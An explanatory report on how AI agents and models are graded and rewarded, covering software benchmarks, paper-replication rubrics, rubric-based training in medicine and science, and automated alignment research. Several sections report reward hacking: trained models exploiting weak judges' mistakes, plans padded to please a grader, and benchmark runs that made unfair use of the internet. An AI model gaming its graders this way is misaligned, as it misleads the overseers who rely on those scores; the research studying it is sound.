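SWE-bench hides its tests, so the model can't use them to find its mistakes. Agents can handle much larger jobs when they can run the checks themselves. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt argues that checks that are easy to run help both during training and while the agent works. During training, developers can use them to reward good work and measure progress. While working, the agent can write tests, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat for as long as the budget lasts. A poor decision rarely ruins the project, because a later test will probably reveal it.

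Greenblatt ranks tasks by how well AI systems do on them, from best to worst:

1. Software tasks that the agent can check easily and cheaply for itself.
2. Tasks that the developer can readily check for training, but that the agent can't easily check while it works.
3. Tasks that are harder to check even for training.

He thinks the drop in performance from 1 to 2 is much larger than the drop from 2 to 3. If so, the chance to correct mistakes along the way matters more than the training reward. This is an impression rather than a measurement, and the boundaries between the three categories are blurred. On SWE-bench, for example, an agent can't see the official tests but can write some of its own.

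Greenblatt guessed that agents built on the public models of March 2026 could succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years, provided the tasks were easy to check and needed no new ideas. Those tasks are around 20 times longer than the ones agents complete half the time in METR's general set, and he had expected a factor of about four. The tasks that agents could complete 90% of the time were much shorter.

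Part of Greenblatt's evidence comes from two software projects that he estimated would take a person between 3 and 30 years. After he spent an hour or two writing guidance, the agents did what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work on the projects. In one, they came close to beating a large closed-source program in some respects, but their version had bugs and missing features. He does not name the projects, so outsiders can't check his assessment.

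The agents also chose priorities badly, tended to stop early, and needed reminders to clean up their code. The code quality was low, although Greenblatt has since developed methods that he thinks would have made it mostly acceptable. The low quality fits METR's findings. An agent that works until its tests pass will fix the faults that the tests detect, but the tests don't detect working code that is hard to read.

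Greenblatt expects the advantage to shrink on work that depends on judgement, and he thinks agents' judgement is improving substantially more slowly than their general abilities. He also expects trial and error to work less well on software that needs careful overall design, such as systems with many parts running at once. When he gave his agents an AI research problem that was easy to check but already well optimized, they made a few days' to just over a week's worth of progress, mainly because they were bad at finding and choosing ideas.

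### Adding the reviewer's criteria to the grader

Better tests would fix some of these errors, but fixing the rest requires a grader that also checks what a reviewer looks for. Cognition, a company that sells coding agents, built a benchmark on this principle. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*).

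Besides testing whether the code works, FrontierCode runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code. They should fail there, because a test that passes would not have caught the fault. FrontierCode also limits which files the agent may change and by how much, and a model judge compares the code's style with the maintainers' written criteria. To avoid rejecting correct work, another model can adapt FrontierCode's tests to the names the agent chose, which would have solved the `get_annotation` problem. A solution scores zero if it fails any criterion that the maintainers marked as a blocker.

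One task asks for a new function that prints warnings. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the others directly to the same place. The output is correct, so the code would pass an ordinary test. But if somebody later changed where the function sends its warnings, only the first line of these warnings would go to the new place. The maintainer had made this problem a reason to block the code.

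Model judges may not be reliable enough to replace reviewers altogether. Mathlib, the mathematical library for Lean, is a good place to test them because Lean checks that the proofs are correct, so reviewers only decide whether a contribution follows the library's conventions and is worth including. *MathlibPR*, a benchmark based on the library's pull requests, found that models and coding agents struggled to tell contributions that were ready to merge from ones that Lean accepted but people revised or never merged.

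Some evidence suggests that models released in 2026 write more acceptable code. In June, Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on FrontierCode's 100 hardest tasks. On the revised version, LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main* lists 53.4% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 54.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 in October. These scores are not strictly comparable, partly because the revision gives zero to runs that made unfair use of the internet, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Developers may also have started to train for this kind of grading, in which case Goodhart's law applies to the new criteria too.

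Higher scores don't show that the gap between tests and review has narrowed, because pass rates on tests alone may have risen just as fast. Among the five models in METR's merge study, the gap seemed to widen by about 10 points a year, but this trend was weak and no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best when released. Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* questioned whether the maintainers' acceptance rate had improved at all. A commenter on the post objected that the study stopped just before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, where most people had noticed a jump in quality.

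## Reproducing research: splitting a project into gradable requirements

To repeat a published experiment, someone writes the code, runs it and compares the result with the published one. Scientists do not publish tests for the code along with their papers, and the final result is a poor substitute. It can differ slightly because of chance or different hardware, even when the code is right, and a badly wrong result does not show where the mistake is. A rubric is more informative because it gives partial credit, which can reveal progress even when no attempt fully succeeds.

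### One experiment, 14 requirements

A researcher at MATS, a training programme in AI safety, tried this on a 2018 experiment by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. It was an early test of debate as a way of supervising AI, and it works like this:

1. A small neural network, the judge, learns to recognise handwritten digits from only six pixels of each image.
2. Two players see a whole image. One argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one.
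3. The players take turns revealing pixels until the judge can see six.
4. The judge picks the winner.

The players choose their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by playing out many possible continuations of the game.

The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct implementation and gave the task to 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, with three attempts each. Nearly all the attempts before GPT-5 failed to reproduce the experiment, and most of those from GPT-5 onwards succeeded. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, which came out about three years before GPT-5. GPT-3.5 could define the digit classifier but made basic mistakes, such as failing to train it on so few pixels or letting the players move at random. GPT-4 Turbo put placeholders where the difficult code should have been. One of o1's three attempts was the first to contain a genuine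 tree search and debate. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts succeeded.

The researcher concludes from this that a task can look unverifiable simply because nobody has yet made a decent attempt at it. In 2023 this task would have looked impossible to train on, because the attempts were so bad that a grader would have found almost no difference between them. Once models produced partial solutions, a grader could use the same 14 requirements to tell better attempts from worse ones.

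Poor attempts explain only part of the difficulty, though. An expert could always have graded an attempt at the debate experiment because the correct method was known, but experts may disagree about even a well-developed research direction. The evidence also comes from a single task, and the experiment has been public since 2018, so the later models may have seen solutions in training.

Counting how many requirements an attempt meets can also be misleading. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote code that looked mostly correct but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign on the liar's turns. With that error, the liar chooses pixels that help the honest player, so the attempt could meet nearly all the requirements without testing debate.

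### How PaperBench turns a paper into a tree

One solution is to give the important requirements more weight. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, did this for 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference, which they split into 8,316 requirements. Their benchmark, built at OpenAI, works as follows:

1. An agent receives a paper and some clarifications from its authors. It does not see the requirements and may not use the authors' code.
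2. The agent writes its own code, including a script that runs all the experiments.
3. The script runs on a fresh machine, so the agent cannot pass off numbers it typed in as results.
4. A model judge marks each requirement as met or not met.
5. A weighted average turns these marks into a score between 0% and 100%.

The requirements form a tree, with the whole replication at the top. It splits into the paper's main contributions, which split into smaller and smaller outcomes until an expert who knows the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. Each of these smallest requirements, called leaves, is that the code for a step is correct, that the step ran, or that its result matches the paper's.

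Two research engineers drafted each tree, and one of the paper's original authors then corrected and approved it. This took several weeks per paper, and the team approached 42 authors to find 20 who would help. They weighted each part by its importance relative to the parts beside it, regardless of difficulty.

Suppose someone wrote a small tree for the debate experiment and used it to grade an attempt with the missing minus sign. The requirements and weights below are invented:

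| Part (weight) | Requirement (weight) | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Judge (1) | Code trains the judge on six pixels per image (1) | Yes |
| Judge (1) | The training ran (1) | Yes |
| Debate (2) | Players take turns revealing pixels (1) | Yes |
| Debate (2) | Players choose pixels by tree search (1) | Yes |
| Debate (2) | The liar tries to win (2) | No |
| Result (2) | The judge's accuracy matches the published figure (1) | No |

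The judge part scores 1, because the attempt meets both of its requirements. The debate part scores (1 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 4 = 0.5, and the result part scores 0. The whole attempt scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) / 5 = 0.4, or 40%, even though it meets four of the six requirements. Adding the minus sign would raise the score to 60%. If the judge's accuracy then matched the published figure, the score would rise to 100%.

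Weights matter even more in the real trees. One paper's tree has 1,963 leaves, and 1,815 of them test only whether some step ran. If every leaf counted equally, those would make up 92% of the score. But the choice of weights is partly arbitrary, and Starace and colleagues accept that many other versions of their trees would be equally valid. If the result part in the example had a weight of 5 instead of 2, the same attempt would score 25%.

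### Can a model judge grade the leaves?

Grading one attempt by hand can take an expert tens of hours. The model judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, costs about $66 per attempt. To test the judge, the researchers graded partial replications of five papers and compared their marks with the judge's. They measured agreement using the F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's passes that are correct with the share of true passes that the judge finds. The judge scored 0.83 out of 1, while random marking scored 0.49.

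Errors in grading individual leaves partly cancel out across hundreds of leaves, unless the judge is consistently too generous or too strict. The judge was best at deciding whether results matched (0.94) and worst at deciding whether code was correct (0.72). This weakness matters because the early agents earned nearly all their credit for code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 35.4% on the code requirements, 1.8% on running the code and 0.7% on matching the results. The researchers did not test the judge on submissions designed to fool it, leaving that to future work. Such tests would matter a great deal if developers used these trees as training rewards.

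### Scores, then and now

In the main comparison at PaperBench's launch in April 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average, at 21.0%. The researchers also recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. On a subset of three papers, with three people trying each, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, against 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. o1 led at first but hardly improved after the first hour, and people overtook it after about a day. The best human attempts scored only 8.9% on matching the results, so a low score on this benchmark does not imply incompetence.

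Today's best models have been tested on *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a similar benchmark in other fields whose scores are not comparable with PaperBench's. It has 93 tasks in areas such as antenna design, chemistry and robotics, each based on a key experiment from a published paper. A score above 90% counts as a full reproduction. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 59%, but fully reproduced only 13 of the experiments, and 71 were not fully reproduced by any of the ten agents tested.

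The agents lost the most marks at the last stage. Astra averaged 73% for setting up the scientific model, 69% for running it and 53% for showing that the results supported the paper's claim. On one task, about a component that feeds light into a chip, it got full marks for running the simulation and 41.9% for the last stage. Of the 304 attempts by the ten agents that scored at least 80% on both setting up and running, only 53 were full reproductions. These figures suggest that the last part of a replication can be much harder than the rest, although in the debate experiment rising partial credit did lead to full success.

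The ranking is less certain. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the requirements that needed interpretation, although it was also one of the models being ranked and comes from the same company as Astra. Astra scored less than a point higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, so a slight bias could have changed the order.

Code can also run without errors while doing something different from what the paper describes. *SA-Bench* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) checked for this by splitting 30 machine-learning papers into 1,491 claims about how the method works. A model judge scored each claim from 0 to 1 by reading the agents' code, without running it. The best agent averaged only 0.301, but that agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not among the strongest models by then. The agents did best on single values they could copy from the paper, such as a training setting, and worst on experimental procedures,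 where they had to get the datasets, comparisons and measurements all right. Agent software designed to produce working code made almost no difference to the scores of the two stronger models tested.

The difficulty of a replication depends heavily on what the agent receives. In CORE-Bench, agents get the original code and data and only have to make them work. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) treats accuracy on that benchmark as saturated and introduces a corrected version and another with tasks from new fields. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) instead asks agents to test 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences without giving them the new data, and awards partial credit at 3,128 checkpoints.

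### New research has no tree

All these benchmarks start from a finished paper, whose authors had already decided which data to use, which experiments to run and when the evidence was good enough. The requirements largely record those decisions, which an agent doing new research has to make itself.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, received each paper's question but no hint of its methods or findings. It had six days, $3,000 of model usage and computing power for experiments to write a paper good enough for the conference. One of the original researchers then reviewed the result. Ordinary conference review would have been a noisier test.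 When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired their computing environments and wrote a script that reproduced all their results, which is the sort of thing PaperBench rewards. People fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Even so, both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

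In the paper that scored 2, the agent investigated whether changing a language model's internal parameters can control its personality traits. The agent chose five traits, such as formality and cheerfulness, without a principled reason. It trained the model on text full of words typical of each trait, then measured the traits mainly by counting such words, so the reviewer thought the measure might be circular. He also saw no practical use for the method, since it did no better than an existing one in a fair comparison.

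The other paper was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables of data loses accuracy because the data has changed. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no internal signal could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent also proposed a detector that ignored the model's internals, but Nguyen thought it mostly repeated earlier work.

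Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. The agent studying personality traits had planned to explore for 36 to 48 hours but stopped after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A tree could contain a requirement such as "the choice of traits is well justified", but the judge would then need much of the reviewer's expertise to grade it.

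Two papers, with one review each, are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers, so they may have been unfair to a different approach. Some of the researchers had also publicly argued that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely to come soon. But the reviewers' objections are specific, and making a sweeping claim on weak evidence is a fault regardless of who points it out. The team repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software and saw many of the same problems, although this agent found a dataset with real changes in it. Neither run used the strongest models now available.

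The agents could also ask AI reviewers for feedback. Their own reviewer rejected every draft and raised many of the faults that the human experts later found most serious. But it mixed these with minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that training with a reliable AI reviewer could bring quick progress. Their experiment cannot show whether this reviewer was reliable, because both of the agents' papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. A simple test would be to have it review the original researchers' papers too.

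## Medical answers and research plans: training on expert checklists

PaperBench uses its rubrics only to measure agents, but a developer can also use a rubric's score as the reward in training. Researchers have tried this most in medicine and science, where a question can have more acceptable answers than an answer key could list.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

The training works as in RLVR, and only the grading differs:

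1. An expert or a language model writes the criteria for one prompt and gives each a weight. The weight is positive for something a good answer does and negative for something it avoids.
2. A model judge reads each answer and marks every criterion yes or no.
3. A formula turns the marks into a reward between 0 and 1.

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace rubrics to educational testing. They call yes-or-no rubrics atomic, because the judge decides only whether an answer meets a criterion, not how well.

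Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the formula as follows:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and g is 1 if the judge marks it yes and 0 if no. An answer's score is the total weight of the good things it does and the bad things it avoids, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

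*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a medical question about a 50-year-old man with dangerously acidic blood. The user asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table applies five of the rubric's seven criteria to two invented answers. Answer A calculates 780 mEq, shows the working and recommends giving the full dose. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but leaves out the calculation.

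| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 5 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | No | Yes |
| Explains that a partial dose avoids complications | 4 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 3 | Yes | No |
| Gives the full dose without mentioning the risks | −1 | Yes | No |

The weights add up to 18, ignoring the minus sign. Answer A scores (5 + 3) / 18 = 0.44, and answer B scores (5 + 4 + 1) / 18 = 0.56. Training would correctly favour B, but the margin is uncomfortably small given that A recommends five times the reference dose. The margin is small because, in a weighted sum, points for correct arithmetic can make up for dangerous advice.

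The margin depends on the weights. In their experiments with this kind of formula, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the numbers with one weight per category: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. With those weights, A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.60.

Gunjal and colleagues point out that RLVR is a special case of this method. If the rubric has a single criterion, "the answer matches the known correct one", the reward is 1 or 0, exactly as in RLVR. Other rubrics are much less dependable, because a model judge makes many mistakes when deciding whether an answer "explains" something, while a program that compares two numbers almost never does.

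### How doctors wrote HealthBench

The best-known medical rubrics are those in HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in May 2025. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 conversations in 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that language models generated some of the conversations and that others came from people trying to make models fail. OpenAI selected the conversations for difficulty.

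Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model writes the reply. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, such as including a particular fact or avoiding technical jargon (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025). The 48,562 criteria average about ten per conversation. Each is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty, according to TechRound.

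HealthBench treats penalties slightly differently from the formula above. It subtracts them from the points earned, then divides by only the positive points available. Answer A would score (5 + 3 − 1) / 17 = 0.41, and answer B would score 9 / 17 = 0.53.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades the answers. OpenAI found that the model agreed with doctors' marks about as well as the doctors agreed with each other, The Decoder reports. That is a sensible standard for a test, because no grader can agree with all the doctors when they disagree among themselves. It is weaker evidence that the grader is suitable for training, because training changes the answers to raise the grader's marks.

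### Training on rubrics that models wrote

Few developers can recruit hundreds of doctors for every training set. Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, had language models write the rubrics instead. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions with reference answers. GPT-4o used the reference answers to write the medical rubrics, and o3-mini did the same for science. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria per question. The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

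For comparison, they trained the same model on simpler rewards. In one version, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 with no guidance. In another, it rated the answer against the reference answer. A third used the same four general criteria for every question, such as being concise and factually correct.

The best rubric method beat the unguided ratings by a relative margin of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Its advantage over ratings based on a reference answer was small but consistent. The general criteria did badly because they missed what each question required.

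In the best method, the judge read all the criteria and then gave the answer one overall rating from 1 to 10, instead of using the weighted formula. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights easier to interpret but harder to tune. The main results are therefore stronger evidence for giving the judge a checklist than for adding up scores for each criterion.

A further experiment used HealthBench's own questions, about 3,500 for training and 1,000 for testing, and so could compare model-written rubrics with the physicians'. The scores depended on what the judge had in front of it during training:

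| What the judge could see besides the question and answer | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9% |

Model-written rubrics did about as well as those written by physicians, which helps anyone who can't afford to hire physicians. However, most of the benefit seems to come from giving the judge an expert's answer, regardless of its form. Gunjal and colleagues claim that even their weakest rubric significantly beat the reference answer alone, but the difference is only 0.3 percentage points.

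GPT-4o-mini both gave the training rewards and graded the main HealthBench comparison. If the trained model had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes, its score would have risen. The gain was much smaller on the multiple-choice questions, which don't have this weakness.

Training with and without the negative criteria gave the same score, 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that language models write poor negative criteria, because a useful one has to anticipate a mistake that another model will make.

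### Research plans from published papers

The real test of a research plan is to carry it out, which is slow and expensive. But supervisors routinely criticise students' plans before any experiment starts. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model at Meta on an automated version of this criticism. They produced the criteria from published papers:

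1. A language model reads a paper and picks out up to three of its insights.
2. For each insight, the model describes the problem the researchers faced before they had it. The model then writes 15 criteria for a good plan and a summary of the paper's solution.
3. Another language model cuts the criteria down to the best 10 and keeps the best problem from each paper.

The machine-learning set alone contains 6,872 problems for training, each from a different paper accepted at a leading conference. One problem is to find a way to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. About half of its criteria repeat requirements in the problem, such as full automation. The rest cover things that aren't in the problem, such as that the plan should compare consecutive versions of the documentation to decide when to stop revising.

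The criterion about when to stop seems to describe the paper's own method, so a good plan that took another route could lose marks. The repeated requirements may be too easy to meet. *PaperGym*, a later method for the same task, separates the question from the rubric because otherwise a model can earn the reward by paraphrasing the question.

Goel and colleagues also used a frozen copy of the model they were training, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, as the grader, and let it see the criteria. For each criterion, the grader listed which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan broke. The guidelines forbid things like vagueness, overlooked flaws and unnecessary effort. A criterion counted as met only if the grader found no violation. The reward was the unweighted share of criteria met, and plans over 750 words lost marks because plans in early versions had grown much longer during training.

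The team then recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from before and after training. Three experts judged each of 100 problems, with 45 minutes per comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. All three preferred it on 31 problems, and all three preferred the original plan on 2. The trained model's plans were rated 7.9 out of 10 on average, up from 7.3, so the original plans were already decent.

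The experts preferred the trained model's plans most often for meeting the stated requirements (77% of comparisons), and nearly as often for likely results and scientific soundness. But they found its plans less clear (preferred in 44% of comparisons) and less feasible (36%). The feasibility result matches a fault in the grader. As training went on, the grader scored the plans higher for avoiding unnecessary effort, while Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model not used for the rewards, scored them lower.

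The overall scores diverged in the same way after about 120 training steps, with the grader's still rising and Claude's not. Later plans contained superfluous detail that may have led the grader to score them too highly. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100. They could choose it because a stronger model was available, and they note that a company training the strongest model in existence would need human experts to make that choice.

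The experts rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan. As a check on automatic grading, three frontier models compared the same pairs of plans as the experts. The models' majority verdict agreed only weakly with the experts', at 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Automatic grading is therefore too noisy to trust on any one plan, though it can still show a difference over hundreds of them. Experts can also disagree about proposals, and nobody carried out these plans to see who was right.

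Training in one field also helped in others. A model trained only on medical papers improved by 15% on machine-learning problems, as judged by the three frontier models. It may have learned what makes a plan good in any field, but it may also have partly learned to write plans that model judges rate highly. The experts didn't check this result, because they assessed only the model trained on machine-learning papers.

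### Credit that the judge should not have given

Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, wanted to measure how much of a rise in rubric score reflects real improvement. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions and on science questions, using model-written rubrics. For each subject, they ran the same training once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, and once with a strong judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three newer models from different companies also graded the answers, but its grades didn't affect the rewards.

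Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected. The results were very different for the two judges:

| Training run | Share of new credit that the panel rejected |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | Rose from 63% to 75% |
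| Medicine, strong judge | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

On ordinary answers, the weak judge had wrongly passed only 10% of medical criteria and 20% of science criteria, measured against the panel. Its overall error rate was therefore a poor guide to training, where the model kept producing answers that the judge misgraded. Models two and four times larger showed the same pattern on the medical questions.

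Training with the weak judge helped at first, as measured on HealthBench, an independent check. The model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 even as its training reward kept climbing. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

The judges' errors fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, a judge credited an answer that met only part of a criterion. In the bicarbonate example, this would mean crediting an answer that names the formula but never applies it. In the second, a judge credited a claim that the answer only implied, such as the reason for a small dose when the answer gives just the dose. In the third, a judge accepted a statement that was on the right topic but missed the specific point. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors as the weak one, divided among the three groups in nearly the same proportions.

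Running three frontier models throughout training is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign in the model being trained. They showed it the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. As training works, the model behaves more similarly with and without the rubric. With the weak judge, this measure stopped improving at about the point when the panel's scores peaked, but the problem was not visible in the training reward.

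In the same experiment, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the medical rubric. After training with the weak judge, it never scored above 0.38 without seeing the rubric. The model could already satisfy most of the criteria when it could see them, so much of what it had to learn from training was which criteria to expect.

The panel can also make mistakes. Medical and science experts marked a separate set of answers, and the researchers scored each model's agreement with them using a version of the F1 score that averages over passes and fails. The panel members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, the strong judge 80, and the weak judge 76 in medicine and 75 in science. By this measure, the strong judge was as accurate as the panel checking it, so the panel may have been wrong to reject some of the credit it gave. Panel mistakes are a less likely explanation for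 the weak judge's results, because its errors grew so much during training.

### Criteria that nobody wrote down

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric omits something important. To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without seeing it. In the second comparison, the panel rated each answer from 1 to 7 on general qualities such as accuracy and relevance.

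On the medical questions, after training with the strong judge, the two comparisons gave opposite results. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The ratings show what had changed:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Factual correctness | 4.9 | 4.0 |
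| Conciseness | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| Relevance | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Safety | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Overall | 4.9 | 3.9 |

A possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Less than 9% was on things it should avoid, including errors. This imbalance is hard to correct because experts can list what belongs in a good answer but not every way it could be misleading or long-winded. In training, the share of criteria the model met about what to include rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met about what to avoid fell slightly. Its answers also became nearly three times as long.

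Longer answers contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims overall. Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the rubric tended to contain more errors, but about the same proportion of their claims were wrong. The number of errors still matters because a patient may act on any one of them.

The comparison without the rubric was not neutral, though. The panel had instructions to count false claims, rate conciseness separately, and score a long list with several errors below a short accurate answer. These preferences are reasonable, but they are another written standard, and they penalise what the rubrics had encouraged. No physicians compared the answers, so some might have preferred the longer ones.

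A stronger judge helped here as well, though it can't make up for criteria missing from the checklist. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge, compared with 2.26 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 points instead of 1.65. But even in science, the model trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original.

The drop was much smaller on HealthBench's questions, at 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effects there to HealthBench's rubrics, which put 22.5% of their weight on things to avoid. That can't explain the ratings the panel gave without a rubric, because the model had not trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the panel did not see them. The questions probably account for the difference. The researchers had only one training run for each combination of judge and subject. They consider the imbalance in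 the rubrics a likely mechanism but have not yet tested it by changing the rubrics' weights.

### Letting a program check what it can

One way to reduce the judge's errors is to give it less to judge. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, developed such a method at Huawei for questions about images, such as reading a chart or counting objects. Their rubrics divide the criteria into two kinds:

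- If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a number or a time, a language model copies that value out of the answer and an ordinary program compares it with the correct one. The language model can't see the correct value, so it can't copy that by mistake.
- For any other criterion, a model judge compares the answer with a written reference and gives no credit, half credit or full credit.

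Neither model is given the image. A model that had it might work out the right answer itself and credit that answer to a response that never gave it.

The method also prevents small merits from making up for serious faults. The rubric labels each criterion as essential or additional, and an answer gets a reward of zero if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.

In an audit, the team wrote 1,000 bad responses and counted how often the grader gave them undeserved credit. The rate was 18.0% on responses designed to fool the grader and 11.5% on responses that never stated a final answer. When a model judge did the program's work, the rates were 21.2% and 15.1%. When the language model could see the correct values, they were 22.4% and 15.7%. Each part of the method therefore lowers the rates by a few percentage points.

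Yu and colleagues trained the same model on each of three collections of questions, once with ordinary RLVR and once with their method. The model averaged 73.5 over 15 benchmarks before training, between 76.4 and 77.4 after RLVR, and between 77.7 and 78.2 after the new method. The team chose the best version from each run by its score on those same benchmarks, which probably inflates the results for both methods.

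The method would be harder to apply to medicine. About 60% of the criteria in the training data for Huawei's grader concerned a value that a program could check. In the bicarbonate rubric, a program could check the dose, but a judge would still have to decide whether the answer explains the risks. The method also doesn't address missing criteria. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models write their rubrics and that rubric quality can become a bottleneck.

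Their rule about essential criteria would fix one problem in the bicarbonate example and create another. Answer A recommends the wrong dose, which fails an essential criterion, so its reward would drop from 0.44 to zero. Answer B gives the reference dose and explains the reason for it, but it would also get zero because it doesn't meet the formula criterion, which the rubric labels essential too.

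## Alignment experiments: giving an open research question a score

Nobody carried out the research plans that Meta's model wrote, so their scores rested on opinions about what would probably work. In some fields an experiment takes only an hour or two, and a program can turn the result into a number. An agent can then try an idea, see its score and try another, without anyone judging the plan. Anthropic has tested this on alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend.

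### Searching against a programmed evaluator

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that packed hexagons in Wei's example, was an earlier search of this kind. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe it, the search works like this:

1. A person writes an evaluator, a program that runs any proposed solution and returns one or more scores. The person also supplies a starting program, which can be crude.
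2. Language models read some of the earlier programs and their scores, then suggest changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
4. The system stores the results, and the better programs become starting points for later suggestions.

In RLVR the model itself changes. Here the language models stay the same, and the progress accumulates in the stored programs.

In mathematics the evaluator can be very simple. If the aim is to find the largest graph with some property, the evaluator checks that the graph has the property and returns its size. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. The method doesn't work for problems that require someone to do experiments by hand.

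### A weak teacher and a strong student

Most questions in alignment don't come with an evaluator, so Anthropic's researchers picked a question for which they could build one. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem by having a weak model supervise a strong one. In the main task in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, a model sees two replies to a user and predicts which is better. The weak model labels the training examples, often wrongly, and the strong model learns from those labels. The open question is how to train the strong model to do as well as it would have with correct labels.

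The score is called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

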